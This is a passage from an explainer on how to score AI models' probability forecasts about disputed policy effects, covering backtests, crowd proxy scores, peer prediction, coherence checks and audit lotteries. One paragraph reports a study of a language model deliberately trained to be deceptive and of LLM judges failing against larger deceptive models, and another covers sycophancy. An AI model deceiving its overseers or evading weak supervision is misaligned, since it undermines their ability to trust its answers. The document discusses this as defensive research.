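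The difficulty of predicting the future can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.4 scored only about 50% even on advances from before its cutoff, which it might have read about. The wording of the questions may be part of the reason. Wu and colleagues created false claims by altering true ones, and some altered claims are hard to rule out. One question asks whether researchers will find a certain drug property without any improvement in opioid pain relief in mice. The answer key lists "no", but a laboratory could have found that result too.

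The questions weren't impossible, however. On yes/no questions about 100 advances in AI, people were right 73% of the time, and GPT-4o was right 52.5% of the time with the same evidence. The participants answered after many of the advances had happened, so some familiarity may have helped them, although Wu and colleagues told them to skip any they recognized. GPT-4o was also the oldest OpenAI model in the study.

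| Test | What the model predicts | What the question already provides | Result after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vivalt | The size of a reported effect | The study's plan, and the fact that it took place | About half the squared error of always predicting zero |
| Hewitt and colleagues | The size of an effect on survey answers | The material that participants saw | High correlation, but effects too large |
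| Lee and colleagues | The sign of a reported effect | The setting and the sign of a related finding | 72% correct |
| Wu and colleagues | Whether an advance happens by a date | A description of the advance | About 50% correct |

Whether an advance happens by a certain date depends on who is working on it, how much money they have and whether the experiments succeed. In the effect-size questions, all of that is given. A claim about a minimum wage rise is more like an effect-size question, because it is only about what the rise would do if it took effect.

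### Human forecasters

*Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) covers 100 projects from the Social Science Prediction Platform, a website where researchers ask visitors to predict their results. More than 4,700 people made 53,298 forecasts for these projects, and results were available for 66 of the projects. The human forecasters also overestimated effects on average, but the average forecast was still a good guide to the actual effect.

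Academics were slightly more accurate than other people, but expertise in the study's field didn't help. People who were more confident in their forecasts were less accurate. A scorer who uses economists as a benchmark should therefore choose them for their past accuracy, not their specialism or confidence. DellaVigna and Vivalt also show how to improve the combined forecast by giving more weight to accurate forecasters and shrinking the predicted effects. A developer could shrink a model's forecasts in the same way, as long as the correction comes from earlier studies, not those in the test.

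Vivalt's models and the platform's visitors answered different questions, so their errors aren't directly comparable. A fair comparison would give both the same plans on the same day. The platform already collects human forecasts before results come out, so adding model forecasts would be simple.

### How many disputed policies the tests covered

Very few of Vivalt's questions concern claims that voters and politicians argue about. None of the 36 papers estimates the effects of minimum wage increases, immigration or state Medicaid expansions. The closest are a study of school phone bans and a study of limits on buying sugary drinks with SNAP benefits, the federal food assistance for people on low incomes. US states and schools have adopted these policies amid public argument.

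| Questions | All papers since January 2026 | Papers since May 2026 (Astra's test) |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 1,459 | 862 |
| From studies without random assignment | 49 | 14 |
| About the effects of a disputed policy | 49 | 14 |

The last two rows count the same questions, 35 about phone bans and 14 about sugary drinks. They make up 3.4% of the full sample and 1.6% of Astra's.

A looser definition of "disputed" would add 275 questions from the nursing-home audit, which partly concern racial discrimination, and 46 about public support for breaking up large companies. That would bring the total to 370, or a quarter of the sample. But those studies measure how nursing homes respond to applicants and what changes people's opinions, not the effect of a policy on the people it is meant to help.

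One other recent test, *HouseholdBench* (Huang, Ferreras Garrucho and colleagues, 2026), uses policies outside trial registries. It tested how well models could predict what US households reported in surveys after events such as a stimulus payment or a job loss. On the numerical questions of this type, Claude Fable 5.1 had 13.6% less error than a forecast of no response to the event. However, the stimulus questions concern payments in 2001 and 2008, long before any model's training cutoff. And the models predicted what households reported afterwards, not how much of it the event had caused.

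Accuracy on one subject may not carry over to another. In Li and colleagues' test, Claude Opus 4.6 had an average Brier loss of 0.129 on questions about the weather and 0.219 on questions about politics. The comparison is rough, because there were only 64 political questions and the cutoffs were unreliable, but the differences between subjects were much larger than those between the Claude models. Vivalt's results are good evidence that models can predict many effects in registered trials. They are weak evidence about the same models' credences on minimum wages. (A later section discusses when a record on answered questions can support trust in answers to unanswerable ones.)

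### What a test on disputed policies would need

A backtest on disputed policies would first need registered plans for studies without random assignment, like the plan Wyse and Meyer registered for their Medicaid study. Such plans are rare, so the scorer could also use tests that the two sides agreed on in adversarial collaborations, or write her own question as soon as a law passes and specify which analysis will be used to answer it.

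Even if a study was published after a model's training cutoff, the data behind it may have been public earlier. Trials mostly avoid this problem because the researchers usually hold the outcome data until they report the results. Studies of minimum wages, however, often use public employment figures. A model with a cutoff in April 2026 may have been trained on figures for California's fast-food restaurants in 2024 and 2025, even if it was trained on no study of them. It could then partly reconstruct an estimate that an economist publishes later. That skill is useful, but it differs from predicting a new policy's effect. Testing the ability to predict requires policies whose outcome data and studies both appear after the cutoff.

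Authors' names can also reveal an answer. A model that knows a minimum-wage study is by Neumark or by Dube could guess the sign of the estimated effect from the author's earlier papers, without knowing anything about the labour market studied. The scorer should remove names from the plans, or ask each question with and without them and compare the forecasts. She should also have rival teams agree on the analysis in advance, or score the model against both teams' estimates. Otherwise a good score may only mean that the model can predict what a particular economist will find.

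The test would also need many separate disputes. If a study supplies ten questions whose errors have a correlation of 0.5, they are equivalent to about 1.8 independent questions under the formula used for the Mariel papers. Getting the equivalent of 100 independent questions would therefore take about 55 studies. Vivalt's search for results from 2026 found two suitable studies. At that rate, collecting 55 would take more than 25 years, so the scorer would have to look well beyond the existing registries.

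A test whose questions depend on a few disputes would also reward gambling. Paleka and colleagues describe a forecaster in 2023 who picks a winner for the next US presidential election and bases every political forecast on that guess. The same could happen if 50 minimum-wage questions all depended on one unsettled point of method, with each side equally likely to be right. A calibrated model would give 50% on every question and have a loss of 0.25. A model that gave 100% to the answers implied by one side would have a loss of either 0 or 1. If ten models gambled independently, at least one would almost certainly get a perfect score and top the ranking.

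Each question should ask for the probability that the effect exceeds each of several stated sizes, so that the scorer can tell whether the model exaggerates effects or underrates the chance of a null result. The scorer should compare the model with a forecaster who always predicts zero and with one who always relies on past research, which for minimum wages could mean predicting the median elasticity in Dube and Zipperer's repository. The scorer should also report results for disputed policies separately, since good forecasts about tutoring programmes and newspaper subscriptions could otherwise hide poor forecasts about the disputed ones.

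Whenever a state changes its minimum wage, she can write the questions that day, ask the current models, and store their dated answers, without waiting for enough old studies to accumulate. No later result can leak into those answers. The first scores would take a year or more, and developers may have replaced the models by then, but she could put the same questions to each new model until the first results appear.

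## Scoring against other forecasters when no outcome will come

No backtest or new trial can resolve whether at least a million fewer people would have been working in 2025 if Congress had passed a $15 federal minimum wage in 2021. A scorer can still ask other forecasters the same question and measure how close a model's credence is to theirs. This works only if their forecasts tend towards the truth and the scoring gives nobody a reason to report anything other than what they believe.

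### An average of the crowd

The simplest stand-in for the outcome is the average forecast of a panel. Witkowski and colleagues first push that average away from 50%, which gives the *extremized mean*. If the panel's average is y, the extremized mean is

y^α / (y^α + (1 − y)^α)

An α of 1 leaves the average unchanged, and larger values push it towards 0 or 1. They used α = 2, which had worked best in earlier seasons of the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament on world events. If the panel's average for the minimum wage claim is 30%, the extremized mean is 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.49), or about 0.16. A model's forecast of 20% then has a loss of 0.002, and a forecast of 40% has a loss of 0.06.

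Extremizing can help because each forecaster may know something the others don't. Suppose a coin lands heads either 80% or 20% of the time, with equal probability. Two people each toss it once in private, and both see heads. Each should give the next toss a 68% chance of heads, but someone who knew about both tosses would say 76%. The average of their forecasts, 68%, is too cautious. If the two people had watched the same toss, 68% would be right and extremizing would be a mistake.

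Witkowski and colleagues tested the method on tournament forecasts by 426 people on 98 questions, such as whether Angela Merkel would win the next German election. For each of 210 pairs of forecasters with at least 60 questions in common, they drew two random sets of 30 questions. They scored both forecasters against real outcomes on one set and with proxy scores on the other. The same forecaster did better on both sets 65% of the time.

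Scores based on thirty real outcomes can also favor the wrong forecaster. When the researchers used real outcomes for both sets, the same forecaster won both only 71% of the time, which implies that each set identified the better forecaster about 82% of the time. Allowing for those errors, they estimate that proxy scores identified the better forecaster 73% of the time.

With four questions or fewer, proxy scores did slightly better than scores based on real outcomes, presumably because luck has a large effect on scores from so few outcomes. With more questions, real outcomes did better. The proxy's performance seemed to be levelling off below theirs, as it would if the proxy were slightly biased (the theorem in section 9 requires an unbiased proxy).

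The tournament ranked these forecasters on real outcomes, so they were trying to predict events. The test shows that a crowd average can identify good forecasters in that setting, but not how they would forecast if they knew they would be scored against the crowd.

### Accuracy on other questions

A proxy score is more useful if it also predicts accuracy on other questions. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) tested this for 515 Good Judgment forecasters by splitting each person's questions into random halves. Distance from the crowd on one half had a correlation of 0.60 with actual error on the other. Actual error on the first half was a better predictor, with a correlation of 0.74, but none of the study's measures that can be calculated without outcomes predicted error better than distance from the crowd. Scores on reasoning tests had a correlation of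 only 0.27 with accuracy.

*Proxy Scores as a Real Time Forecaster Evaluation Tool*, by Himmelstein, Budescu and Ho, describes a smaller study in which the correlation was lower. In five rounds, 175 people forecast events in politics, economics and the Covid pandemic. The researchers calculated each forecaster's expected Brier loss if the crowd's probabilities were correct. When the crowd gives an event 25% and a forecaster gives it 15%, the expected loss is 0.25 × 0.85² + 0.75 × 0.15², or about 0.20. As with the expected loss in section 1, the only part that depends on the forecaster is the squared distance between their forecast and the crowd's, so on a yes/no question this score ranks forecasters in the same order as the plain distance does.

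Expected and real losses had a correlation of 0.66 on the same questions. According to Atanasov and Himmelstein, the average correlation fell to 0.43 when the researchers split the 11 events into groups of five and six, in all 462 possible ways, and compared expected losses on one group with real losses on the other.

Proxy scores separated poor forecasters from the rest better than they separated good forecasters from very good ones. Himmelstein and colleagues found that choosing forecasters with proxy scores helped mainly because it screened out those who make large errors. A model whose credences are far from a well-chosen panel's on most questions therefore deserves suspicion, but one whose credences are close may be no better than several others.

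All these questions resolved, most within months. Forecasters of elections and Covid cases regularly find out that they were wrong, but nobody finds out what an unadopted minimum wage would have done. The crowd may therefore be less accurate on questions of that kind, and the correlations may not hold for them.

### Reciprocal scoring

*Reciprocal scoring* asks forecasters to predict other forecasters, which they may start doing anyway once they know that the crowd supplies the answer. The organizer divides forecasters with strong records into two separate teams and pays each person according to how close her forecast is to the other team's median. Karger and colleagues argue that the best way to predict careful, accurate people is to work out the right answer. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) proposes the same method for forecasts about threats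 to humanity's survival, where feedback is also slow or absent.

Rewarding forecasters for agreeing with each other can fail because they can agree on a careless answer. Suppose Anna, Bob and Charlie forecast deaths from pandemics over the next century and win a prize only if all three give the same number. They could all say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Each answer is an *equilibrium*, meaning that if all three choose it, nobody gains by switching alone.

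Karger and colleagues rule out the lazy answers with two assumptions. The first is that Bob and Charlie know that at least one of the three always does the serious modelling. The second is that everyone expects serious modelling to lead to the same number. Together, these leave 500 million as the only answer. Recruiting people with good records makes the first assumption reasonable. The second is doubtful for minimum wages, since Dube and Neumark both do serious modelling and have disagreed for years.

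In June 2021, the researchers tested the incentives on ten questions that would soon resolve, including the oil price, Covid deaths in India and the temperature in Sydney on 30 June. They randomly assigned 1,284 people to three groups. One group competed for prizes based on accuracy, and another for prizes based on closeness to an expert panel's forecasts. In the third, a lottery decided the prizes. The table gives median errors, standardized so that the lottery group's mean is zero and lower is better.

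| What decided the prizes | Participants | Error of central forecasts (main measure) | Error across five stated percentiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real outcomes | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| The panel's forecasts | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| A lottery | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 |

The researchers couldn't distinguish reciprocal scoring from ordinary Brier incentives on the main measure. Reciprocal scoring did slightly worse on the second measure, and the difference was statistically significant. Both groups beat the lottery group on both measures.

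The panel consisted of 17 "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in an earlier tournament, and the researchers offered them prizes for accuracy against real outcomes. Participants were therefore predicting the forecasts of people who had an incentive to predict outcomes accurately. The experiment didn't test unresolvable questions, where neither the panel nor the participants can be scored against an outcome.

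The second study did use it. In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen experienced forecasters predicted how many Americans would die of Covid that year under each of 13 policies or bundles of policies, including the mask mandate discussed in section 2. The teams couldn't communicate with each other, yet they ranked the policies similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.83. They expected a bundle of a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order to prevent the most deaths, over 40,000, and a $20 billion vaccine prize to prevent the fewest.

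In an anonymous survey afterwards, 12 of the 19 forecasters who responded said they had always reported their exact beliefs. The other seven said their reports had sometimes differed from their beliefs, by about 15% on average.

Karger and colleagues then compared the ranking with later research. A study of 114 European regions found that restrictions on large gatherings were among the least effective measures, and the forecasters had also ranked them near the bottom. But several studies found only weak evidence that stay-at-home orders worked, and the forecasters had ranked these as the best single policy. The forecasters were considering a stricter order than most US states imposed, so their ranking may not have been wrong.

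Even a perfect match would have been weak evidence. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* points out that forecasters could have reached it by repeating the results of the most prominent paper. Two separate teams could also agree because both had repeated that paper.

One of the forecasts did resolve. The forecasters' median for total US deaths in 2020, without any sudden policy change, was about 280,000, and they put the chance of more than 333,000 at 25%. The actual figure was about 379,000. Teams can therefore agree closely about which policies work best while the baseline forecast of deaths is far too low. This result doesn't prove bias, because a calibrated forecaster misses by this much fairly often.

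### Why forecasters may ignore what only they know

Reciprocal scoring can also discourage people from using private information. Suppose every forecaster knows CBO's estimate that a $15 minimum wage would eliminate 1.4 million jobs, and each also has equally reliable private evidence. Anna's evidence points to 0.6 million, so her best estimate is 1.0 million. She also expects the others' private evidence to average 1.0 million. If they give it the same weight as CBO's figure, their forecasts will average 1.2 million, and she will score best by forecasting 1.2 million too.

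The others can reason in the same way and move their forecasts closer to CBO's, which gives Anna a reason to move further. This continues until everyone reports 1.4 million and the reports no longer reflect anyone's private evidence. Forecasters who also care about being right would stop earlier. Karger and colleagues avoid the problem in their formal model by assuming that forecasters start with no shared information about the answer, which is unrealistic for a policy with a well-known official projection.

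Their practical remedy is to use large teams whose members share what they find. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all 50 miss it is only 0.5%. But the team's median will hardly move unless whoever finds the article persuades the others.

### Rewarding surprisingly common answers

*Peer prediction* methods reward an answer for how much it helps predict other people's answers, rather than for agreeing with them. Drazen Prelec's *Bayesian truth serum*, published in 2004, is the best-known relative of these methods. Each respondent gives an answer and predicts what share of people will give each answer. An answer earns credit if it is more common than respondents predicted.

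Suppose a large group of economists must say whether a minimum wage rise cost jobs. They all start out believing that either 40% or 10% of them will find evidence of job losses, with equal probability. An economist who finds such evidence takes it as a sign that others will too, and predicts that 34% will say yes. One who doesn't find any predicts 22%.

If 40% then say yes, the average prediction was only about 27%. "Yes" earns credit even though most economists said no. Prelec's formula takes the natural logarithm of the actual share divided by the geometric mean of the predictions, which gives +0.42 for "yes" and −0.20 for "no". (Respondents also earn points for predicting the shares accurately.)

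If the other economists answer honestly, both kinds of economist get a higher expected score by answering honestly too. One who found evidence of job losses has an expected score of 0.17 for saying yes and −0.12 for saying no. One who found no such evidence has an expected score of 0.02 for saying no and −0.33 for saying yes.

An honest answer can still be wrong, for instance if the 40% who said yes all relied on the same flawed dataset. The argument also assumes that everyone starts with the same beliefs about how opinions are distributed, but rival camps in the minimum wage dispute probably don't.

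### Peer prediction for language models

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) applies peer prediction to language models. A separate model, the "expert", estimates the probability that model A will give a particular answer. It then reads model B's answer to the same question and estimates again. B's score is the increase in the log probability of A's actual answer. If reading B's answer raises that probability from 50% to 80%, B scores ln(0.8/0.5), or 0.47.

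The expert can be much weaker than the models it helps to score. Qiu and colleagues took a model with 8 billion parameters that earlier training had made deceptive and retrained it on pairs of high-scoring and low-scoring answers. The model recovered most of its lost truthfulness, even when the expert had only 135 million parameters. When they had a language model judge the answers directly, the judge did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times its size.

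The researchers measured truthfulness on questions with known answers, so the result is encouraging, but not direct evidence, for questions that people can't check. Their proof that honesty is an equilibrium requires the models to share prior beliefs, or the pool to be large and diverse. If A and B both learned a false claim about minimum wages from the same paper, B's wrong answer helps the expert predict A's, and B earns credit for it.

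*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) proposes the Bayesian truth serum as a training reward to discourage models from telling users what they want to hear. The theory behind the serum assumes that respondents' private signals are independent given the overall distribution of answers. Models that share a misconception can satisfy this assumption and still all be wrong, because the misconception is part of the distribution.

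### How similar models' mistakes are

Language models learn from much of the same text, and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that pairs of models often choose the same wrong answer, especially when both models are accurate. Two models with no publicly stated connection gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

Adding models to a panel may therefore improve it little. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models failed a question, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the correct answer on 98.4% of questions, but the vote gave no way to tell which one was right.

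Forecasting questions provide more direct evidence. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 resolved Metaculus questions. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, and Spiro concludes that the three amount to "a single oracle with noise".

The correlation between the models' errors exaggerates how similar the models are, because Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for both. Suppose two models give random probabilities with a standard deviation of 0.2, unrelated to each other or to events, and half the events happen. Their errors would still have a correlation of 0.86.

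A better sign of shared bias is that all three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. Averaging their forecasts would leave a bias of about 11 points. These are old models, and some had probably seen some of the answers in training, so the bias may be larger or smaller in current models.

If the models on a panel share a bias, scoring them against the panel's average can rank a worse model above a better one. Suppose half of a set of policy claims are true, but the panel gives every claim 70% because its members were trained on the same one-sided literature. Scored against the plain average, a model that also gives 70% has a loss of zero, and a model that gives 50% has a loss of 0.04. Scored against the truth, the first model would have an average loss of 0.29 and the second 0.25. Extremizing with α = 2 increases the error by turning the panel's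 70% into 84%, as if each member had contributed separate evidence. For models that share nearly all their information, α should be close to 1.

Models can also converge on an easy answer without communicating. If developers train them all to be noncommittal about politics, every model may assign 50% to every question about a disputed policy. They would then all get perfect proxy scores, even though their forecasts would be uninformative.

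A scorer can avoid some of this by leaving the model under test and others from the same developer off the panel, and by preferring models that fail on different questions. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) gives a way to measure this on questions with known answers. For two models, it takes every pair of answers in which at least one is wrong and calculates the share in which both models give the same wrong answer. It then compares that share with a baseline from other models, since some wrong answers are common to almost every model.

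Adding people with good forecasting records should also help, though perhaps only to a limited extent, because they may share the models' biases. In Spiro's data, human forecasters' biases before ChatGPT's release varied across five subject areas much as the models' did, with a correlation of 0.87. Five subjects are too few to establish a pattern, but a shared bias is plausible because the models learned from what people wrote.

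## Coherence tests, random audits and evidence from similar questions

Members of a panel may share the biases of the model they are supposed to check, so a scorer also needs evidence that doesn't depend on other forecasters. She can look for contradictions among the model's credences, pay for answers to a random sample of the questions, or study the model's record on similar questions that have resolved.

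### A contradiction that costs five cents

Suppose a model gives 20% to the claim that a state's next minimum wage rise will have an own-wage elasticity below −0.4, and 15% to the claim that the elasticity will be below −0.2. Any elasticity below −0.4 is also below −0.2, so the second credence shouldn't be lower than the first. The model's credences are *incoherent*, meaning they break the rules of probability.

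A bettor who can trade at the model's prices will profit from this. He sells the model, for 20 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if the elasticity is below −0.4. He then buys from the model, for 15 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if the elasticity is below −0.2. He is five cents ahead, and if he has to pay $1 on the ticket he sold, he collects $1 on the one he bought. Philosophers call this a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that wins whatever happens.

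Replacing both credences with 17.5% removes the contradiction and lowers the total Brier loss in every possible case.

| True elasticity | Model's loss to the bettor | Total Brier loss with 20% and 15% | Total Brier loss with 17.5% twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below −0.4 | $0.05 | 1.3625 | 1.36125 |
| Between −0.4 and −0.2 | $1.05 | 0.7625 | 0.71125 |
| Above −0.2 | $0.05 | 0.0625 | 0.06125 |

The guaranteed improvement in total loss is only 0.00125, and the loss on one claim can still rise. If the elasticity is below −0.4, for example, lowering the first credence from 20% to 17.5% raises the loss on that claim from 0.64 to 0.68. The contradiction also doesn't show which credence was wrong. Better information might have led the model to 20% and 40%, or to 5% and 15%.

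A model can be coherent but badly wrong. A model that gave a 90% probability to an elasticity below −0.4 and 95% to an elasticity below −0.2 would pass this test, although most of the studies in Dube and Zipperer's repository found smaller effects.

### How often models contradict themselves

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models' forecasts follow ten rules of probability, using questions from forecasting sites and questions generated from news articles. The models answered each related question separately. The table gives results for six of the rules, with minimum wage examples added. In each pair of figures, the first is for questions from forecasting sites and the second is for questions from news articles. The failure rates are for OpenAI's o1-mini, and the correlations are between the size of each model's contradictions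 and its Brier loss, across the models tested.

| Rule | Example | Failure rate | Correlation with Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A claim and its negation add up to 100% | "Jobs fall" and "jobs don't fall" | 58%, 52% | 0.60, −0.36 |
| Rewording doesn't change the credence | "Jobs fall" and "employment declines" | 56%, 53% | 0.57, 0.13 |
| A claim is no more likely than what it implies | Elasticities below −0.4 and −0.2 | 27%, 18% | 0.51, 0.21 |
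| The credence in "A and B" fits the credences in A and in B | "The law passes and jobs fall" | 24%, 23% | 0.68, 0.54 |
| The credence in A, times the credence in B if A is true, equals the credence in both | "The law passes", and "jobs fall if it passes" | 41%, 66% | 0.92, 0.71 |
| Today's credence equals the average of the credences expected after new evidence | "Jobs fall", before and after a study reports | 47%, 45% | 0.20, −0.11 |

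A contradiction counts as a failure if it is at least as large as giving 50% to a claim and 60% to its negation. The 20% and 15% in the minimum wage example are less than half as bad on the same scale, so they would not count.

Across all ten rules, the correlation with the Brier loss was 0.62 for the forecasting sites and 0.49 for the news articles. The correlations for a model's error rate on a test of college-level knowledge were not much lower, at 0.55 and 0.38. Much of the link may therefore exist because more capable models do better at everything, as Paleka and colleagues acknowledge.

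When the researchers adjusted GPT-4o-mini's forecasts to satisfy one rule, the forecasts followed that rule more closely but did not reliably become more coherent on other rules or more accurate. This doesn't contradict the guarantee in the minimum wage example, because the researchers measured accuracy only on the original question, not on the whole set of related questions.

The last rule in the table is useful for claims that will never resolve. Suppose a model gives 70% to "minimum wages reduce employment" and 30% to the next study finding job losses. It also says its credence in the broad claim would be 80% after such a finding and 50% otherwise. Its credence today should then be 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 59%, not 70%. The 70% would be coherent if the model gave the study a two-thirds chance of finding losses, and the scorer can check the model's forecast of the study's result when the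 study appears. But the correlations for this rule are poor, so passing it is little evidence of accuracy.

Recent models still give incoherent probabilities. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked 15 models for the probabilities of 14 related events about a stock's next-day return. They calculated the largest profit that a bettor could guarantee per dollar staked. It averaged 0.2 cents against OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and 20 cents against Mistral Small 3.2. (The minimum wage example gives 2.5 cents, because the bettor stakes a dollar on each of two claims.) The models' rankings by coherence and by accuracy had a correlation of 0.91. The stock returns may have been in some models' training data, which would have made those models both more accurate and more coherent.

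The wording and format of a question also affect coherence. In Andrews and Sarkar's tests of GPT-OSS-120B, irrelevant remarks from the person asking could raise incoherence about tenfold. Asking about all 14 events at once almost eliminated incoherence. A scorer should therefore put related questions to a model in separate sessions, as different voters would. If she asks them together, the answers may be more coherent than the ones users get.

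Complete coherence doesn't guarantee better forecasts. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of reconciling GPT-5.1's forecasts on related questions. A language model with no special training removed every contradiction but made the average Brier loss 4% worse. Moving the forecasts to the nearest coherent set also removed every contradiction, and improved the loss by 2.8%. The best method, a small model trained to read the reasoning behind all the related forecasts, left some contradictions but improved the loss by 9.3%. Without the reasoning, the improvement was only 2.7%, so most of the gain came from the reasoning.

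Training models to be coherent could weaken the link between coherence and accuracy. Paleka and colleagues point out that a model can satisfy the rules on negation, rewording and new evidence by answering 50% to every question. Training on real outcomes is safer. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) cites an experiment in which this training also reduced contradictions on Paleka and colleagues' checks.

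### Answering a random share of the questions

Coherence checks don't require answers, but the scorer may be able to pay for studies that answer a few questions. Suppose she has 200 policy questions that studies could answer and enough money for about ten studies. She records the model's credences, then selects questions at random, giving each a 5% chance. She commissions a study for each selected question and multiplies the resulting Brier loss by 20. Questions that weren't selected count as zero. To estimate the model's average loss, she adds these values and divides by 200.

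In general, if a question has probability q of selection, its loss L counts as L/q when selected and zero otherwise. The average over many lotteries is

q × L/q + (1 − q) × 0 = L

The estimate is therefore unbiased. A loss of 0.49 counts as 9.8 in one lottery out of 20 and as zero in the rest, which averages 0.49. For the same reason, a model minimizes its expected loss by reporting its real credence on every question, including the 95% that nobody will study. If the scorer held the lottery before the model answered, a developer who learned the result could improve the model's answers to the selected questions only.

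The weights matter most when q varies between questions. Some questions may need only a cheap new analysis of existing records, while others need an expensive trial. The scorer could study 20% of the cheap questions and 2% of the expensive ones, giving them weights of 5 and 50. Without the weights, her average would mostly reflect the cheap questions.

Random selection makes the estimate much less precise. Suppose the model gives 70% to all 200 claims and 140 of them are true, so its average loss is 0.21. If each question has a separate 5% chance of being studied, the number of studies would usually fall between 4 and 16, and the estimated loss would have a standard error of 0.086. Drawing exactly ten questions at random lowers the standard error to 0.057. A model that always gives 50% has a loss of 0.25, only 0.04 higher, so ten studies can't reliably show which model is better. With a large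 pool of such questions, it would take about 84 studies for the difference to be twice its standard error.

The scorer can learn more from each study if she first makes quick estimates of all 200 losses, for instance by scoring against a panel. If the ten real losses average 0.05 more than their estimates, she adds 0.05 to the average estimate for the whole set. Because she chose the ten at random, this correction cancels the errors in the quick estimates on average. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* examines a similar problem, estimating a model's score on a large test from its answers to a few questions. When new models were more accurate than earlier ones, a new method that corrected its predictions in a similar way consistently beat a plain average over a random sample, while none of the existing methods did.

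In *Could Gambling Save Science*, Hanson (1990) proposed markets in which people bet on scientific disputes, with an "audit lottery" for markets too small to pay a judge. In his example, a market holds $10, the judge charges $5, and at most 10% of the money may be spent on judging. The organizers therefore gamble the $10 for a chance at $50, which is one in five at fair odds. If they win, every bet is worth five times as much and they can pay the judge. If they lose, the bets are worthless and no verdict is needed. The fivefold increase is the weight 1/q applied to money, with q = 1/5.

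Hanson credits a 1983 economics textbook by Mitchell Polinsky. In a later blog post, *Bets As Signals of Article Quality*, he suggests using a small percentage of the money bet on research papers to fund attempts to replicate them. Abramowicz (2021) makes a related proposal for compensating people who lose money because of new legislation. A tribunal would value 1,000 claims instead of millions, and the holders of those claims would share the whole fund. *Prediction-Augmented Evaluation Systems* (Gooen, 2018) proposes that people, and later AIs, predict the results of intensive evaluations, which could extend a few expensive judgments to many more cases.

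Bosse and colleagues used the sampling part of this method by having an expert check a random sample of their forecasting questions. Those answers were easy to find, but an answer about a policy effect may need a trial lasting several years. The lottery lowers the total cost of the research without making any study faster. The commissioned studies will also have errors, so the scorer should correct each loss for noise, as in section 9, before applying the weight. Dropping inconclusive studies instead would reintroduce the bias that random selection removes.

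Audits can't estimate a model's average loss on questions that no study can answer, such as the effect of the $15 federal minimum wage that Congress never adopted. For these questions q is zero, so the weight 1/q is undefined.

### The record on questions that did resolve

A model's record on resolved questions is evidence about unresolved ones only if its calibration carries over. If 70% of the resolved claims it gave a 70% credence were true, a scorer who relies on that record has to assume that about 70% of the unresolved claims with the same credence are true as well.

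That assumption can fail because resolved questions are a selected sample. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 70% to each of 200 claims that a policy has a large effect, and half of the claims are true. Researchers can usually confirm a large effect when there is one, but they often struggle to rule one out. If 70% of the true claims and 30% of the false ones resolve, 70 of the 100 resolved claims will be true, and the model will look well calibrated even though only half of all 200 claims are true.

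| Claims given 70% | True | False | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolved | 70 | 30 | 70% |
| Unresolved | 30 | 70 | 30% |
| All | 100 | 100 | 50% |

The model looks perfectly calibrated, but its 70% is far too high for the unresolved claims. Hanson similarly warns that even if most settled scientific questions were once controversial, most old controversies may not have been settled. He suggests that historians follow a random set of scientific questions from several centuries ago to find out.

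Random audits can expose this bias where studies are possible. If the scorer commissioned studies of ten unresolved claims from the table, she would expect about three to be true. If the model were calibrated on those claims, three or fewer would be true only about 1% of the time. Ten studies are too few to distinguish two similar models, but they can reveal a failure this large.

### Testing whether calibration transfers

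A scorer can also test whether calibration carries over between two classes of resolved questions, such as randomized trials and natural experiments:

1. Use the trials to fit a correction. If claims given 80% were true 70% of the time, the correction lowers 80% to 70%.
2. Apply the correction, unchanged, to the model's credences about the natural experiments.
3. Compare the average Brier loss there with the loss from the original credences, and with the loss from a correction fitted on other natural experiments.
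4. Repeat the test in the opposite direction.

If 60% of the natural-experiment claims given 80% are true, the model is overconfident in that class too, and the correction lowers the average loss from 0.28 to 0.25. If 90% are true, the model is underconfident there, and the correction raises the loss from 0.10 to 0.13.

*Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata, 2026) reports tests of this kind on Qwen3-8B, a small open model. The tests measured the model's confidence that its own answers were correct on MMLU and MMLU-Pro, which are multiple-choice, and on TriviaQA and PopQA, which ask for short factual answers. The table gives Brier losses for a simple correction that ignores the subject of the question.

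| Tested on | No correction | Correction from the same set | Best correction from another set | Worst correction from another set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.233 | 0.137 | 0.142 (MMLU-Pro) | 0.439 (PopQA) |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.359 | 0.184 | 0.187 (MMLU) | 0.461 (PopQA) |
| TriviaQA | 0.294 | 0.209 | 0.247 (MMLU-Pro) | 0.319 (PopQA) |
| PopQA | 0.382 | 0.148 | 0.242 (TriviaQA) | 0.464 (MMLU) |

The correction transferred almost perfectly between the two multiple-choice tests. Of the 12 possible transfers, five did worse than no correction, and all five involved PopQA. A likely reason is that the model answered 83% of the MMLU questions correctly but only 21% of the PopQA questions. A correction fitted on questions the model mostly gets right can leave its confidence much too high on questions it mostly gets wrong.

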